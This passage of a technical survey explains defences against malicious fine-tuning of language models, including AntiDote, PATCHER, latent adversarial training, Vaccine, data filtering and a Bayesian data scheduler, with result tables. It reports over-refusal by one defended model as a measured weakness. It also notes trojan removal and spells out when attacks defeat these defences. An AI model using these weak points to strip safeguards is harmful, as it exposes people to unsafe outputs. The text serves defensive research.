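AntiDote still needs harmful answers, because the adversary learns from them what a successful attack is. Sanyal and colleagues took them from two public datasets, BeaverTails and do-not-answer, which together cover 16 categories of harm. The adversary generates new ways of making the model give such answers, but it doesn't generate examples of harm outside those categories.

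The adversary also makes a new patch for every prompt, whereas a real attacker has to find one set of changes that works for all prompts, so the simulation is harsher than reality in this respect. But a real attacker can change every parameter over thousands of steps, and a network that produces low-rank patches in a single pass may never produce similar changes.

Sanyal and colleagues tested ten models by fine-tuning them on data that was 20% harmful. The table gives harmful scores for five of them.

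| Model | Ordinary safety training | Booster | AntiDote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.7 | 8.3 | 5.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 37.5 | 9.1 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1 | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| Aya Expanse-8B | 39.4 | 9.6 | 9.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.2 | 13.5 | 9.8 |

AntiDote usually did a little better than Booster, and fine-tuning accuracy was about the same as without the defence, or slightly higher. The absolute scores are less certain. Sanyal and colleagues report much higher scores in another test of Qwen-2.5-7B, again with 20% harmful data: 60.5 for ordinary safety training, 24.9 for Booster and 20.1 for AntiDote. They do not explain the difference.

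These results also do not establish that AntiDote works against unfamiliar attack data. The test questions came from five collections, but the paper does not name the source of the harmful examples used for fine-tuning. Sanyal and colleagues also report results for 52 "red-teaming attacks", but most of these are either topics for harmful requests or prompts designed to get round refusals. They test what users can make the finished model say without fine-tuning it.

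Another experiment suggests that the adversary has to keep adapting. Sanyal and colleagues gave it a fixed encoding of each prompt in place of the model's current internal vectors. The harmful score of Llama-3.2-3B rose from 5.7 to 33.1, almost its score without AntiDote. They argue that this adversary had no information about how the defended model had changed, so its attacks became outdated. A defender who generated a large set of patches once and trained against them repeatedly might have the same problem.

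### PATCHER: long attacks that the defender reuses

A defender can also broaden the simulation by making each attack longer, but running a new long attack for every update soon takes a lot of compute. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduced PATCHER, which runs one long attack and reuses the result.

PATCHER fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps, changing all of its parameters. Subtracting the original parameters θ from those of the attacked copy gives the attack vector δ. The defender then returns to the original model and trains it for 1,000 steps to minimise

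α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ)

Here L is the loss on the safe set and α is 0.5. The first term trains the model to refuse after the attack has displaced its parameters, and the second trains it to refuse before any attack. The defender updates θ for 1,000 steps while δ stays fixed, then attacks the updated model to get a new δ. The full 15 rounds take 4,500 attack steps, whereas running a new 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 defence steps would take 4.5 million.

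The paper also tests attacks with data from outside the defender's source. The defender simulated attacks with BeaverTails, while the real attacks used BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF or Toxic-DPO. Each attack fine-tuned all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 school mathematics problems. Another language model then graded the answers to harmful questions from three collections. The table shows the percentage of answers given the highest harmfulness grade, averaged over the collections.

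| Attack data | Ordinary safety training (%) | PATCHER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 51.1 | 20.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 55.6 | 34.6 |
| Toxic-DPO | 57.5 | 48.1 |

PATCHER lowered the figure by 30 points against attack data from its own source, BeaverTails, by 21 against PKU-SafeRLHF and by 9 against Toxic-DPO. PKU-SafeRLHF is the smaller change of source, since some of the same researchers made both it and BeaverTails. If a version of PATCHER trained on matching data would have reached 20.9% in every row, the share of protection that transferred, T, is about 0.61 for PKU-SafeRLHF and 0.26 for Toxic-DPO. These estimates are rough because the experiment did not include such matched versions.

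Under the same BeaverTails attack, Booster did no better than ordinary safety training, and TAR did much worse (88.1%). PATCHER's advantage is large, but the comparison relies on the PATCHER paper's own runs of Booster and TAR, and both methods are sensitive to their settings. PATCHER also became less effective as the attacker's dataset grew.

A mathematical result in the paper helps to explain what longer attacks can and cannot achieve. The defender wants the gradient that would make the model safer after the real attack, but can calculate only an approximation from the simulated one. For a small learning rate η, the relative error is at most

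η [ M₋ T_test + M₊ G (T_test − T_train) ] + O(η²)

T_test and T_train are the lengths of the real and simulated attacks, with T_train no greater than T_test. M₋ and M₊ limit how quickly the gradients of the harmful and safe losses can change, and G limits the size of the harmful loss's gradient relative to the safe loss's. The second term in the brackets shrinks as the simulated attack gets longer, and is zero when the two lengths are equal.

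The proof assumes that both attacks use the same data, so it gives no reason to expect a longer simulation to make up for the wrong dataset. In the experiments, lengthening the simulated attack from 50 to 300 steps helped a great deal, but further increases helped less. PATCHER suggests that the simulated and real attacks diverge because their data differs. If so, a defender with plenty of computing power will eventually gain more from better data than from longer attacks.

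### Latent adversarial training: disturbing the model's activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the simulated attack to the model's activations (its internal vectors). Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* for failures that developers have not identified and have no examples of.

For each training prompt x, the defender runs the model as far as a chosen layer and looks for a small vector δ that, when added to the activations there, does the most to make the model fail. The defender then updates the parameters θ so that the model gives the right answer anyway. This amounts to minimising

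max L(θ; x, δ), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where L is the loss on the right answer and ε is the largest disturbance the defender allows. The idea is that deeper layers represent concepts more abstractly than the input does, so a disturbance there may set off a failure without the defender having to find a prompt that causes it, as *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) explains. A targeted version looks for disturbances that cause a particular harmful behaviour, which means the defender has to know what that behaviour is.

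The search for δ can be short. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), which uses LAT to stop models leaking information, takes eight gradient steps to find each disturbance. It disturbs the activations at four depths and sets ε to 2.0. It also trains on undisturbed ordinary prompts to keep the model useful.

LAT has a natural connection with fine-tuning. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input v by a matrix W, and that an attacker's training changes W to W + ΔW. The layer's output becomes

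(W + ΔW)v = Wv + ΔWv

so the attack adds the vector ΔWv to the activations. If this vector is no longer than ε, it is one of the disturbances that LAT searches over, whatever data the attacker used. A defender could in principle prepare for harmless-looking lists and reinforcement learning at the same time.

LAT requires no assumptions about the attacker's data, but it relies on the attack shifting the model's activations by no more than the limit ε. If the defender trained only against shifts of length up to 2 and fine-tuning produces a shift of length 5, LAT gives no assurance. An attacker can usually increase the shift by training for longer. Fine-tuning also changes many layers at once, so disturbances at a few layers may not reproduce its combined effect.

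Casper and colleagues used LAT to remove trojans, hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off, and to defend against kinds of adversarial attack that they had left out of training. Neither result shows that LAT makes a model resist further training. The PATCHER researchers compared LAT with their own method on three kinds of prompt designed to get round refusals, but left LAT out of their main comparison of fine-tuning attacks. The table shows how often each kind of prompt succeeded.

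| Prompt attack | Ordinary safety training (%) | LAT (%) | PATCHER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 53.5 | 47.0 | 15.0 |
| ICA | 12.0 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| PAIR | 95.5 | 55.0 | 53.5 |

PATCHER trained only against parameter changes, so some of its protection carried over to a very different kind of attack. A separate test is needed to show whether LAT, which trains against disturbed activations, also protects against fine-tuning. Vaccine, which also disturbs the model's internal vectors but trains only on safe examples, was designed for fine-tuning attacks.

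### When the defender anticipates the change

A defender who expects the attacker to change something can include variations of it in the simulated attacks. Li and colleagues tried this with IMMA, the defence against imitating an artist's style. IMMA had lost much of its protection when the attacker's captions did not name the artist, so they trained it on five prompts instead of one and repeated the attack. The table gives the similarity gap ratio after the attack with changed captions, where a higher ratio means more protection.

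| Artist | Defence trained on one prompt | Defence trained on five prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 6.46 | 6.48 |
| Tyler Edlin | 8.98 | 10.00 |
| Kilian Eng | 11.84 | 12.80 |
| Thomas Kinkade | 9.13 | 4.41 |
| Kelly McKernan | 9.26 | 10.31 |

The extra prompts made almost no difference for Van Gogh, raised the ratio by about one point for three artists, and halved it for Kinkade. The average fell from 9.1 to 8.8. Against an attacker who used one of the five training prompts, the defence worked about as well as before.

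All five prompts contained the artist's name, as in "A painting by [name]". The defence could therefore still lower its training loss by interfering with the name, which the attacker did not use. This result covers one image method and five similar prompts, so it does not show that a defence trained on more varied prompts would fail. A more informative test would include captions without the name in the simulation, then attack with different captions that also omit it.

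TAR became more resistant once its simulated attackers included one that trained on harmless text first, which gives some reason for optimism. Tamirisa and colleagues had added a kind of attack that was missing, whereas Li and colleagues' defender had added more of a kind already present. But adding the missing kind is not always enough. When Li and colleagues trained a defence with the attacker's higher learning rate, its protection did not return.

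### What more attackers cost

If a defender simulates N attackers for T steps each before every update, each update requires N × T attack steps. With the 64 steps per attack that TAR uses, simulating all 135 combinations of data and settings in the earlier example would take 8,640 steps per update, or about 6.5 million over 750 updates. TAR takes 48,000 steps over the same number of updates because it samples one attacker at a time.

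AntiDote and PATCHER reduce training time in other ways. For Qwen-2.5-7B, Sanyal and colleagues report 0.36 hours for ordinary safety training, 1.86 for Booster, 1.97 for AntiDote and 3.15 for TAR. In the PATCHER experiments, ordinary safety training took 1.00 hour and PATCHER took 2.25. Running PATCHER's attack and defence steps at the same time on separate GPUs cut this to 1.55 hours but raised total memory use from 44 to 91 GB. Reusing attack vectors can also weaken the defence. Computing a new vector every 200 steps instead of every 1,000 reduced the share of the most harmful answers on one set of questions from 18.2% to 8.8%.

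A broader simulation also makes useful behaviour harder to preserve, because the same parameters must meet more demands. With α = 1, PATCHER trained only on the displaced model, which sometimes made the released model incoherent. Sanyal and colleagues saw a related effect when they calculated AntiDote's loss on ordinary tasks with the adversary's patches still in place. Fine-tuning accuracy fell from 90.8% to 85.4% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 95.3% to 90.2% for Gemma-3-27B, while harmful scores rose slightly. Removing the patches before calculating that loss avoided the damage in their tests. But they used only one adversary, and it might be harder to keep a model useful if it had to resist many different ones.

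## How can a model be hardened before release without harmful answers?

A developer can harden a model without harmful answers in two main ways. One, used by Vaccine, is to disturb the model's internal vectors during safety training and teach it to refuse anyway. This gives the model's refusals modest protection. The other is to filter text about a dangerous subject out of the pre-training data, so that the model never learns what an attacker would want to recover. Filtering withstands much longer attacks, but it only keeps specialised knowledge out of the model and does not teach it to refuse. With either method, the developer still has to know what counts as harmful.

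### What "without harmful data" means

Defences said to need no harmful data usually still need harmful prompts, but not harmful answers. Hu and colleagues' defence, for example, relies on a safe set, so someone has to collect harmful prompts, decide that the model should refuse them, and write the refusals.

A safe dataset pairs harmful requests with refusals and has no examples of the model complying. Without such examples, the developer can't calculate how an attacker's training would change the parameters, so they can't use methods such as Booster, which weaken the effect of a simulated attack step. But the developer doesn't need to know how to make a toxin to write a request for help making one and a refusal.

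The developer may still need harmful answers to choose a defence's settings and test the result. Hu and colleagues tried five strengths for Vaccine's disturbance before choosing one. Comparing strengths by harmful score means attacking the model trained with each one, which takes harmful answers. A developer who had none could still train with Vaccine, but would have to copy the strength from someone else's experiments, and it might not suit a different model.

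### How Vaccine disturbs the model

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, first ran the safe set through Llama2-7B before and after fine-tuning on a user's data, and recorded the output of each attention layer (a layer that combines information from different parts of the text). They called the distance between the two sets of outputs embedding drift. The drift was larger when more of the user's data was harmful. In one run it began to climb at about step 1,000, and by step 1,500 the loss on the safe answers was rising too.

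Huang and colleagues conjecture that the drift causes the loss of refusals, because the displaced vectors no longer carry the right information about the prompt. The timing is consistent with this, but the same parameter changes could separately cause both the drift and the loss of refusals.

Vaccine adds an artificial drift during safety training. Suppose that the model has L layers, and that the defender adds a disturbance εₗ to the output of each layer l. Let f(θ, ε) be the average loss on the safe set with these disturbances in place. Vaccine looks for the parameters θ that minimise

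max f(θ, ε), over all ε = (ε₁, …, ε_L) with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

The limit ρ applies to the total length of the disturbance across all the layers. This is the same kind of problem that latent adversarial training solves, but Vaccine finds the disturbance in one step instead of several. It treats the loss as a straight line near the current vectors. If gₗ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output of layer l, then

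f(θ, ε) ≈ f(θ, 0) + Σₗ εₗ · gₗ

For a given total length, this sum is largest when the disturbance points along the gradient:

εₗ = ρ gₗ / ‖(g₁, …, g_L)‖

For example, suppose a model has two layers whose gradients have lengths 3 and 4. Their joint length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. With ρ = 2, the disturbances have lengths 1.2 and 1.6, so the layer with the larger gradient gets the larger disturbance. The predicted rise in the loss is 1.2 × 3 + 1.6 × 4 = 10, and no other disturbance of total length 2 would raise the predicted loss by more.

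Each training step therefore takes two passes over the same batch. In the first, the defender computes the gradients gₗ and builds the disturbance. In the second, the defender runs the batch with the disturbance added, computes the gradient with respect to the parameters, and updates them. The released model contains no disturbances.

The second pass doubles the time per step, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds for Llama2-7B, but uses hardly any more memory. A faster version that does the extra work much less often took 2% longer than ordinary safety training and kept most of the benefit.

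The direction of the disturbance matters. When Huang and colleagues used random noise instead, one setting gave a harmful score of 56.0 and cut fine-tuning accuracy to 73.8%. The calculated disturbance, with ρ = 2, gave a harmful score of 49.0 and an accuracy of 93.6%. Stronger noise lowered the harmful score further, but the model also failed at the user's task.

### Whether Vaccine and T-Vaccine need harmful answers

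Vaccine is a simulation-free defence. It imitates the drift that an attack might cause, but it computes the disturbance from safe answers alone. At each step, its algorithm draws one batch from a set of 2,000 harmful prompts with safe answers and uses that batch for both passes. Harmful answers appear only in the attacks that test the finished model. This contradicts Hu and colleagues, who list Vaccine as using a harmful dataset as well as a safe one and write that it creates its disturbances from the harmful data.

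It is less clear whether developers can use *T-Vaccine* without harmful answers. This later version of Vaccine disturbs only some of the layers so that developers can train on a consumer graphics card. The experiments in *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) used 2,000 safe examples in the alignment stage and a separate set of 200 harmful ones. The harmful examples may help to identify which layers to disturb, or they may have been included only for RepNoise and TAR, two methods tested for comparison that need such data.

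### How much protection Vaccine gives

The table compares harmful scores from two sets of experiments on Llama2-7B, the original by Huang and colleagues and a later one by Hu and colleagues. In both, the user uploaded 1,000 examples and the legitimate task was classifying film reviews.

| Harmful fraction p | Original test, ordinary safety training | Original test, Vaccine | Later test, ordinary safety training | Later test, Vaccine |
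|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.6 | 42.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.05 | 52.6 | 42.8 | 21.9 | 12.1 |
| 0.1 | 55.2 | 48.2 | 33.7 | 28.3 |
| 0.2 | 60.0 | 56.6 | 61.7 | 55.2 |

Vaccine lowered the score in both tests, by at most 10 points. In the later test, it cut the undefended model's score by 45% at p = 0.05, but by only 11% at p = 0.2. Booster did far better in that test, with a score of 25.5 at p = 0.2, though its simulated attack data came from the same source as the data used in the attack.

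The scores in the original test are high because the safety training had not worked well. The Vaccine model scored 43.8 before user fine-tuning and 42.8 after fine-tuning on data that was 5% harmful, so Vaccine preserved nearly all of the little safety the model had. The later test started from a model that refused nearly everything, and fine-tuning on only 50 harmful examples removed much of that safety despite Vaccine.

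The two tests also gave conflicting results about which tasks Vaccine suits. In the original test, it lowered the harmful score by 13.8 points when the user's task was general instruction-following and by 3.4 when it was school mathematics. In the later test, the harmful score for mathematics fell from 14.8 to 3.7, which was lower than Booster's, while the harmful score for instruction-following rose from 40.7 to 43.4. The two teams used different settings and different amounts of harmful data for these tasks, so it's hard to say how well Vaccine would work on a new task.

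Vaccine's protection is stored in the model's parameters, so it remains after the model is released. But these experiments tested it under conditions that a provider would control. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned with a low learning rate because higher rates made the harmful data more damaging without improving accuracy on the user's task. Someone who has downloaded the model can choose a higher rate.

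Vaccine's advantage over ordinary safety training also depends on how the user's training is set up. Safety training in these experiments changed only a small set of added parameters, which the researchers normally merged into the model before adding a new set for the user's task. When they kept training the original set instead, Vaccine's advantage on film reviews shrank from 6.8 points to 3.0. An attacker with access to the model's parameters could look for other changes to the setup that weaken the defence.

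### VaccineBooster: a hybrid that does need harmful answers

Vaccine disturbs internal vectors and Booster simulates a change to the parameters, so a developer could use both. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, combined them in a method called VaccineBooster. They assume the defender knows neither the user's data nor what fraction of it is harmful. The defender still needs harmful data for training, and VaccineBooster uses 1,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails as well as 5,000 safe ones, so it is a simulation-based defence.

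In each training step, the defender first computes Booster's two harmful gradients, g_h before the simulated attack step and g̃_h after it. The defender then uses Vaccine's two passes to get the gradient g_s of the loss on safe examples with the disturbance in place. The update follows the combined gradient

g_s + λ(g_h − g̃_h)

where λ sets the strength of Booster's part. This takes about four times as much computation as an ordinary step, but the developer pays for it only once.

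Akram and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B with 500 examples, all harmful, and then gave it ten harmful prompts. Every defended model had refused all ten before the attack. The table shows how many they refused afterwards and an average score from OpenAI's moderation tool (lower is safer).

| Defence | Prompts refused after the attack | Moderation score |
|---|---|---|
| VaccineBooster, first run | 2 of 10 | 0.315 |
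| VaccineBooster, second run | 4 of 10 | 0.329 |
| Vaccine's part only | 3 of 10 | 0.411 |
| Booster's part only | 5 of 10 | 0.401 |

Akram and colleagues see signs of a trade-off, in which disturbing the vectors makes the content of answers safer and Booster's part preserves explicit refusals. The evidence is weak, as they largely acknowledge. Two runs of VaccineBooster with identical settings differed by two refusals, which is most of the gap between the hybrid and Booster's part alone. If the explanation were right, raising λ from 0.001 to 0.1 should have preserved more refusals, but the number fell from four to three while the moderation score improved.

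Another doubt is that the default λ here was 0.001, whereas Booster's designers used 5. If the researchers kept their default when they tested Booster's part alone, that model may have differed little from one with ordinary safety training. They did not test an undefended model, so their results can't rule this out or show how much protection any of the three defences gave.

Like Vaccine, the hybrid builds its protection into the model's parameters, so the protection would remain after the model is released. Akram and colleagues designed the hybrid for fine-tuning services and tested it against one short attack. That test is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do with a downloaded copy.

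### Removing dangerous knowledge before pre-training

Safety training of any kind leaves a model's knowledge largely in place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from acquiring hazardous knowledge in the first place. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, after removing documents containing knowledge related to biological weapons. As in the TAR experiments, they worked with the proxy knowledge that WMDP tests.

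They identified these documents in two stages. In the first, they used a language model to search 15,231 scientific papers on the proxy subjects for technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. After a second check for relevance and the removal of terms too common in general biology, 6,178 remained. Any document containing at least two of these terms counted as suspect. About 92% of the pre-training documents contained fewer than two and needed no further checks.

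The second stage was a small classifier that estimated how likely each suspect document was to contain proxy knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents. Applying both stages to all the data would add less than 1% to the computation for training the model. They also tried a stricter filter that skipped the classifier and removed every suspect document.

The developer therefore needs labelled examples of the knowledge to remove, although the language model never trains on them and the developer never simulates an attack. The examples also have to vary in format, because a classifier trained only on scientific papers might miss the same facts in a news article. Nearly all the examples available to O'Brien and colleagues were papers, so they had a language model rewrite them as articles, lectures and exams, and added labelled web pages.

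In a test that included ordinary web pages, the keyword list flagged 98% of the documents with proxy knowledge, but more than half of the documents it flagged had none. The strict filter removed 8.4% of the pre-training documents. Another version, which removed a document only if the classifier rated it more likely than not to contain proxy knowledge, removed 0.9%.

The table shows accuracy before any attack. In the completion test, the researchers compared the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the alternatives. Guessing would score about 25% on both tests of proxy knowledge. The last column shows accuracy on a broad test of school, university and professional subjects.

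| Model | Proxy knowledge, multiple choice (%) | Proxy knowledge, completion (%) | General knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Keyword list only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Keyword list, with the classifier added for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

Filtering brought the completion score down to the level of guessing with little or no loss of general knowledge. The multiple-choice score stayed well above 25%, perhaps because a model can sometimes eliminate wrong options without knowing the subject. The researchers had already removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

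### How long filtering withstands an attack

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models twice through a collection of 24,453 papers about the proxy subjects. This took about 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens and 17 hours on two high-end GPUs. Some attacks changed every parameter, while others trained a small set of added parameters. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout. The researchers estimate that these models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with earlier defences.

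The researchers compared filtering with Circuit Breaking, which trains the finished model so that its internal vectors for hazardous text no longer resemble the original ones. Circuit Breaking failed quickly even when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. The same fine-tuning left the filtered models' proxy knowledge unchanged. This would be expected if Circuit Breaking hides knowledge that is still in the model, whereas a filtered model has little to recover.

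The filter's examples and the attack data came from the same collection of papers, as in many tests of Booster. Here the overlap also helps the attacker, because the collection includes papers that specialists used to write the test questions. This makes the experiment a fairly demanding test for biology. It gives no reason to expect protection on subjects the filter doesn't cover, such as chemical weapons. An attacker might also do better if the model had learned related facts from documents the filter missed.

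This protection remains when the weights are published, because every copy of the model lacks the same knowledge. The resistance is still weak, because enough training on the right texts should teach the model the subject. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not many, and that anyone able to run a hundred could run thousands more at little extra cost.

They expect the attacker's main difficulty to be obtaining data. Creating the WMDP collections and questions cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous texts would probably be harder to assemble. Filtering therefore leaves the attacker with much the same problem as a defender who wants to simulate an attack on dangerous knowledge, since both need a large body of correct text.

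However, the developer has to filter the data before pre-training. A company that has already trained a model would have to start again, and anyone building on another company's open-weight model depends on that company's choices.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen filtering by adding false information. They had a language model rewrite the biology papers with errors and included the results in the last part of pre-training. This slowed the attacks slightly at best and often raised the filtered models' scores on proxy knowledge. They suspect even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

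### What filtering does not prevent

A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question together with its abstract. The filtered models did well because they could read the answer in the abstract. A model with web search could find such passages itself, although so could a person with the same search tool.

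Circuit Breaking made the models worse at using these passages, so the two defences complement each other. But no combination withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the passage.

Filtering also seems to do little to preserve refusals. O'Brien and colleagues examined models from Maini and others, who had filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text from the pre-training data, and found that these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones. The researchers suggest that filtering's effect depends on what the attacker wants. Facts about a virus are precise and appear in a small share of documents, so a developer can remove most of their sources. But a model needs no precise knowledge to be willing to insult people or attempt a harmful task, and it can pick up that willingness from text that no reasonable filter would remove.

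## How can a provider defend after the user's data has arrived?

A provider that runs the training can examine the user's uploaded data instead of predicting what it will contain. It can weight the examples so that those that look harmful have less influence, and train on a safe set at the same time. In its designers' tests, one defence of this kind kept the harmful score below 2 on film reviews at every fraction of harmful data tested. Some defences that act after the upload still need harmful answers, either to prepare the model beforehand or to repair it afterwards.

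### How the Bayesian Data Scheduler weights an upload

Hu and colleagues, who argue against simulating attacks, call their own defence the Bayesian Data Scheduler (BDS). For each example i in the upload, the provider stores a number wᵢ, which starts at 0.1. The softmax function turns these numbers into weights:

sᵢ = exp(wᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ)

The weights are always positive and add up to 1. At each training step, the provider takes a batch of safe examples and a batch of user examples and changes the model's parameters θ to reduce

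L_safe(θ) + Σᵢ sᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

Here L_safe is the loss on the safe set and ℓᵢ is the loss on user example i. The formula leaves out some constants and a term that keeps the parameters small. An example whose weight is close to zero has almost no effect on the model.

The provider then changes the numbers wᵢ to reduce the second term further. Each wᵢ moves in proportion to

sᵢ (ℓ̄ − ℓᵢ), with ℓ̄ = Σₖ sₖ ℓₖ

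where ℓ̄ is the weighted average loss over the upload. The number rises if the example's loss is below this average and falls if it is above.

The method is Bayesian because Hu and colleagues treat both the weights and the model's parameters as unknown, and look for values that are probable given the safe set and the upload. They add a little random noise to every update so that training draws samples from these probable values. The customer gets the model from the final sample.

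A Bayesian method also needs a prior, which is what the defender believes about the weights before seeing any data. Hu and colleagues used one with no assumptions about the weights. When they tried bell-shaped priors instead, the harmful score rose from 1.2 to between 20.1 and 21.8. They suggest that a defender who does not know how much of an upload is harmful will impose the wrong constraints.

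### An upload of three examples

Suppose an upload has three examples with losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 2.5, and the values of wᵢ start equal, so the examples have equal weights and the average loss is 1.0. The table shows which way each wᵢ moves and the weights after one step of size 1. Real steps are much smaller.

| Loss | Weight before | Update direction | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | +0.27 | 0.41 |
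| 0.3 | 0.33 | +0.23 | 0.40 |
| 2.5 | 0.33 | −0.50 | 0.19 |

Almost half the weight of the high-loss example has moved to the other two. If the losses stayed the same, the weighted average would now be 0.68, and the next update would move more weight in the same direction.

Softmax is essential here because it keeps the sum of the weights fixed, so they cannot all fall together. If the provider used wᵢ itself as the weight, the update directions would be −0.2, −0.3 and −2.5, so every weight would fall and the model would stop learning the user's task. Hu and colleagues tried this and got a fine-tuning accuracy of 0%. Every weight also falls with a sigmoid function, which maps each number separately to a value between 0 and 1. Accuracy with the sigmoid was 92.2%, but the harmful score was 16.7, compared with 1.2 for softmax.

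The competition has a drawback when the whole upload is harmful. If the three losses were 2.3, 2.5 and 2.7, the average would be 2.5, and the first example's weight would rise even though the example was harmful. The weights can only shift influence between uploaded examples, not reduce the influence of the whole upload, so only the safe set can protect the model in this case. This may be why Hu and colleagues used 5,000 safe examples instead of 1,000 for their test at p = 1. They say the larger set made the defence more stable.

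### The assumption about loss

BDS assumes that harmful examples have a higher loss than ordinary ones under a model that the safe set keeps safe. This is plausible for openly harmful answers, because a model that has learned to refuse a request gives a compliant answer a low probability, and so a high loss. In Hu and colleagues' plots, BDS ended up giving low weights to almost all the harmful examples and higher weights to most of the ordinary ones, with harmful examples making up from 20% to 90% of the data.

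The safe set has to maintain this difference throughout training. When Hu and colleagues removed the safe set, the harmful score at p = 0.1 rose from 1.2 to 77.9. The model could then learn the harmful answers as easily as the film reviews, after which their loss was no longer high. The score is much worse than the 33.7 for ordinary safety training, probably because BDS does its safety training during the user's job, so this version of the model had no safety training.

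A high loss can also mean that an example is unusual or difficult. The full derivation of BDS accounts for this by comparing a model trained on both the safe set and the weighted upload with one trained only on the weighted upload. An example loses weight if its loss is much higher under the first model than under the second, which suggests that the example conflicts with the safe set.

Hu and colleagues avoid training the second model by assuming that it would fit the user's data almost perfectly, so they set its loss to zero. Suppose an obscure legal question has a loss of 2.0 under the first model and would have 1.9 under the second. The gap is only 0.1, but the simplified rule treats it as 2.0. Average accuracy did not suffer in the tests. On school mathematics, BDS reached 18.3%, compared with 15.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. But an average could hide poor learning of a few rare examples,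 which might be the ones a customer cares about most.

It would be more dangerous for BDS to make the opposite error and raise the weights of data that makes the model less safe. Fine-tuning on ordinary-looking lists and mathematics problems can weaken refusals, and BDS might raise the weights of these examples because there is no obvious reason for a safe model's loss on them to be high. Hu and colleagues count their test on clean film reviews as an attack with harmless data, but the undefended model's harmful score in that test was only 1.3, so there was almost no harm for the defence to prevent.

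### How well the Scheduler worked in its designers' tests

The table gives harmful scores for Llama2-7B when the user uploads 1,000 examples and the task is classifying film reviews. BDS used 1,000 safe examples. Lisa is an earlier defence that also trains on a safe set during the user's job.

| Harmful fraction p | Ordinary safety training | Lisa | BDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
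| 0.05 | 21.9 | 14.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 33.7 | 23.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.15 | 49.3 | 31.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 61.7 | 39.1 | 1.3 |
| Average | 33.58 | 21.88 | 1.34 |

Fine-tuning accuracy averaged 93.8% with BDS and 90.4% with ordinary safety training. BDS also worked when most of the upload was harmful. The harmful score stayed between 1.2 and 1.6 from p = 0.3 to p = 0.9, and was 1.8 at p = 1 with the larger safe set. Larger uploads made no difference either, with a score of 1.3 for 10,000 examples, 3,000 of them harmful.

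Changing the source of the attack data also had little effect on BDS. With harmful examples from AdvBench or RealToxicityPrompts, BDS scored between 0.8 and 1.9, whereas Booster's score at p = 0.1 had at least doubled. The safe set came from a version of BeaverTails, so the provider had not prepared for these sources. The result supports Hu and colleagues' view that harmful examples from different sources share a high loss.

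BDS did not need a large safe set either. With only 100 safe examples, the harmful score was 1.7 and fine-tuning accuracy was 93.6%. A small team could write 100 refusals in a day or two.

Most of the protection probably comes from training on the safe set and the upload together, and the weights remove most of the harm that is left. At p = 0.3, the harmful score was 11.2 when Hu and colleagues mixed the two datasets without the weights, and 1.2 when they included the weights. They do not report an undefended score at this fraction, but it was already 61.7 at p = 0.2.

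These scores may be too good. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) report in *Antibody* that the BeaverTails subset used in several earlier papers has overlapping examples in its safety-training, attack and test data. Hu and colleagues took their safe set from an enriched version of BeaverTails, so their data may overlap too. If a test prompt also appears in the safe set, the model has already seen the refusal it should give. The AdvBench and RealToxicityPrompts results do not rule this out, because those tests changed only the attack data and still used BeaverTails prompts to measure harm.

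The defended model also refuses some harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming words, it fully refused 21.2% of the harmless prompts and partly refused another 2.4%. For example, it would not explain how to poison a character in a video game. Hu and colleagues blame the original model's limited understanding of language, but they give no figure for a model without BDS, so the defence may have contributed. The model also complied fully with 11.0% of the unsafe prompts, although some of those answers were innocuous, such as one that rejected a racist premise.

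### Cost and reuse

The provider has to run BDS for every upload. According to Hu and colleagues, one pass through the data took 2.04 minutes with BDS, compared with 2.01 for ordinary fine-tuning, and memory use barely changed. They say this is because updating the weights takes little computation, but that explanation is incomplete, since BDS also has to process a batch of safe examples at every step.

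The basic version learns a separate weight for each example and starts again with every upload. Hu and colleagues also trained a small language model, with 125 million parameters, to read each example and produce its weight. After training on one set of film reviews, it could weight new data without further training. The harmful score was 2.5 on new film reviews and 2.8 on news articles. This version is closer to a conventional detector because it judges new examples by what it learned from old ones, so an unfamiliar kind of attack might be harder for it to detect.

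### Removing examples with a detector

A provider could delete the examples that look harmful and fine-tune on the rest. Hu and colleagues compared BDS with two detectors. One uses a language model to classify whether each example is harmful for fine-tuning. The other, SAFT, looks for unusual patterns in the internal vectors each example produces.

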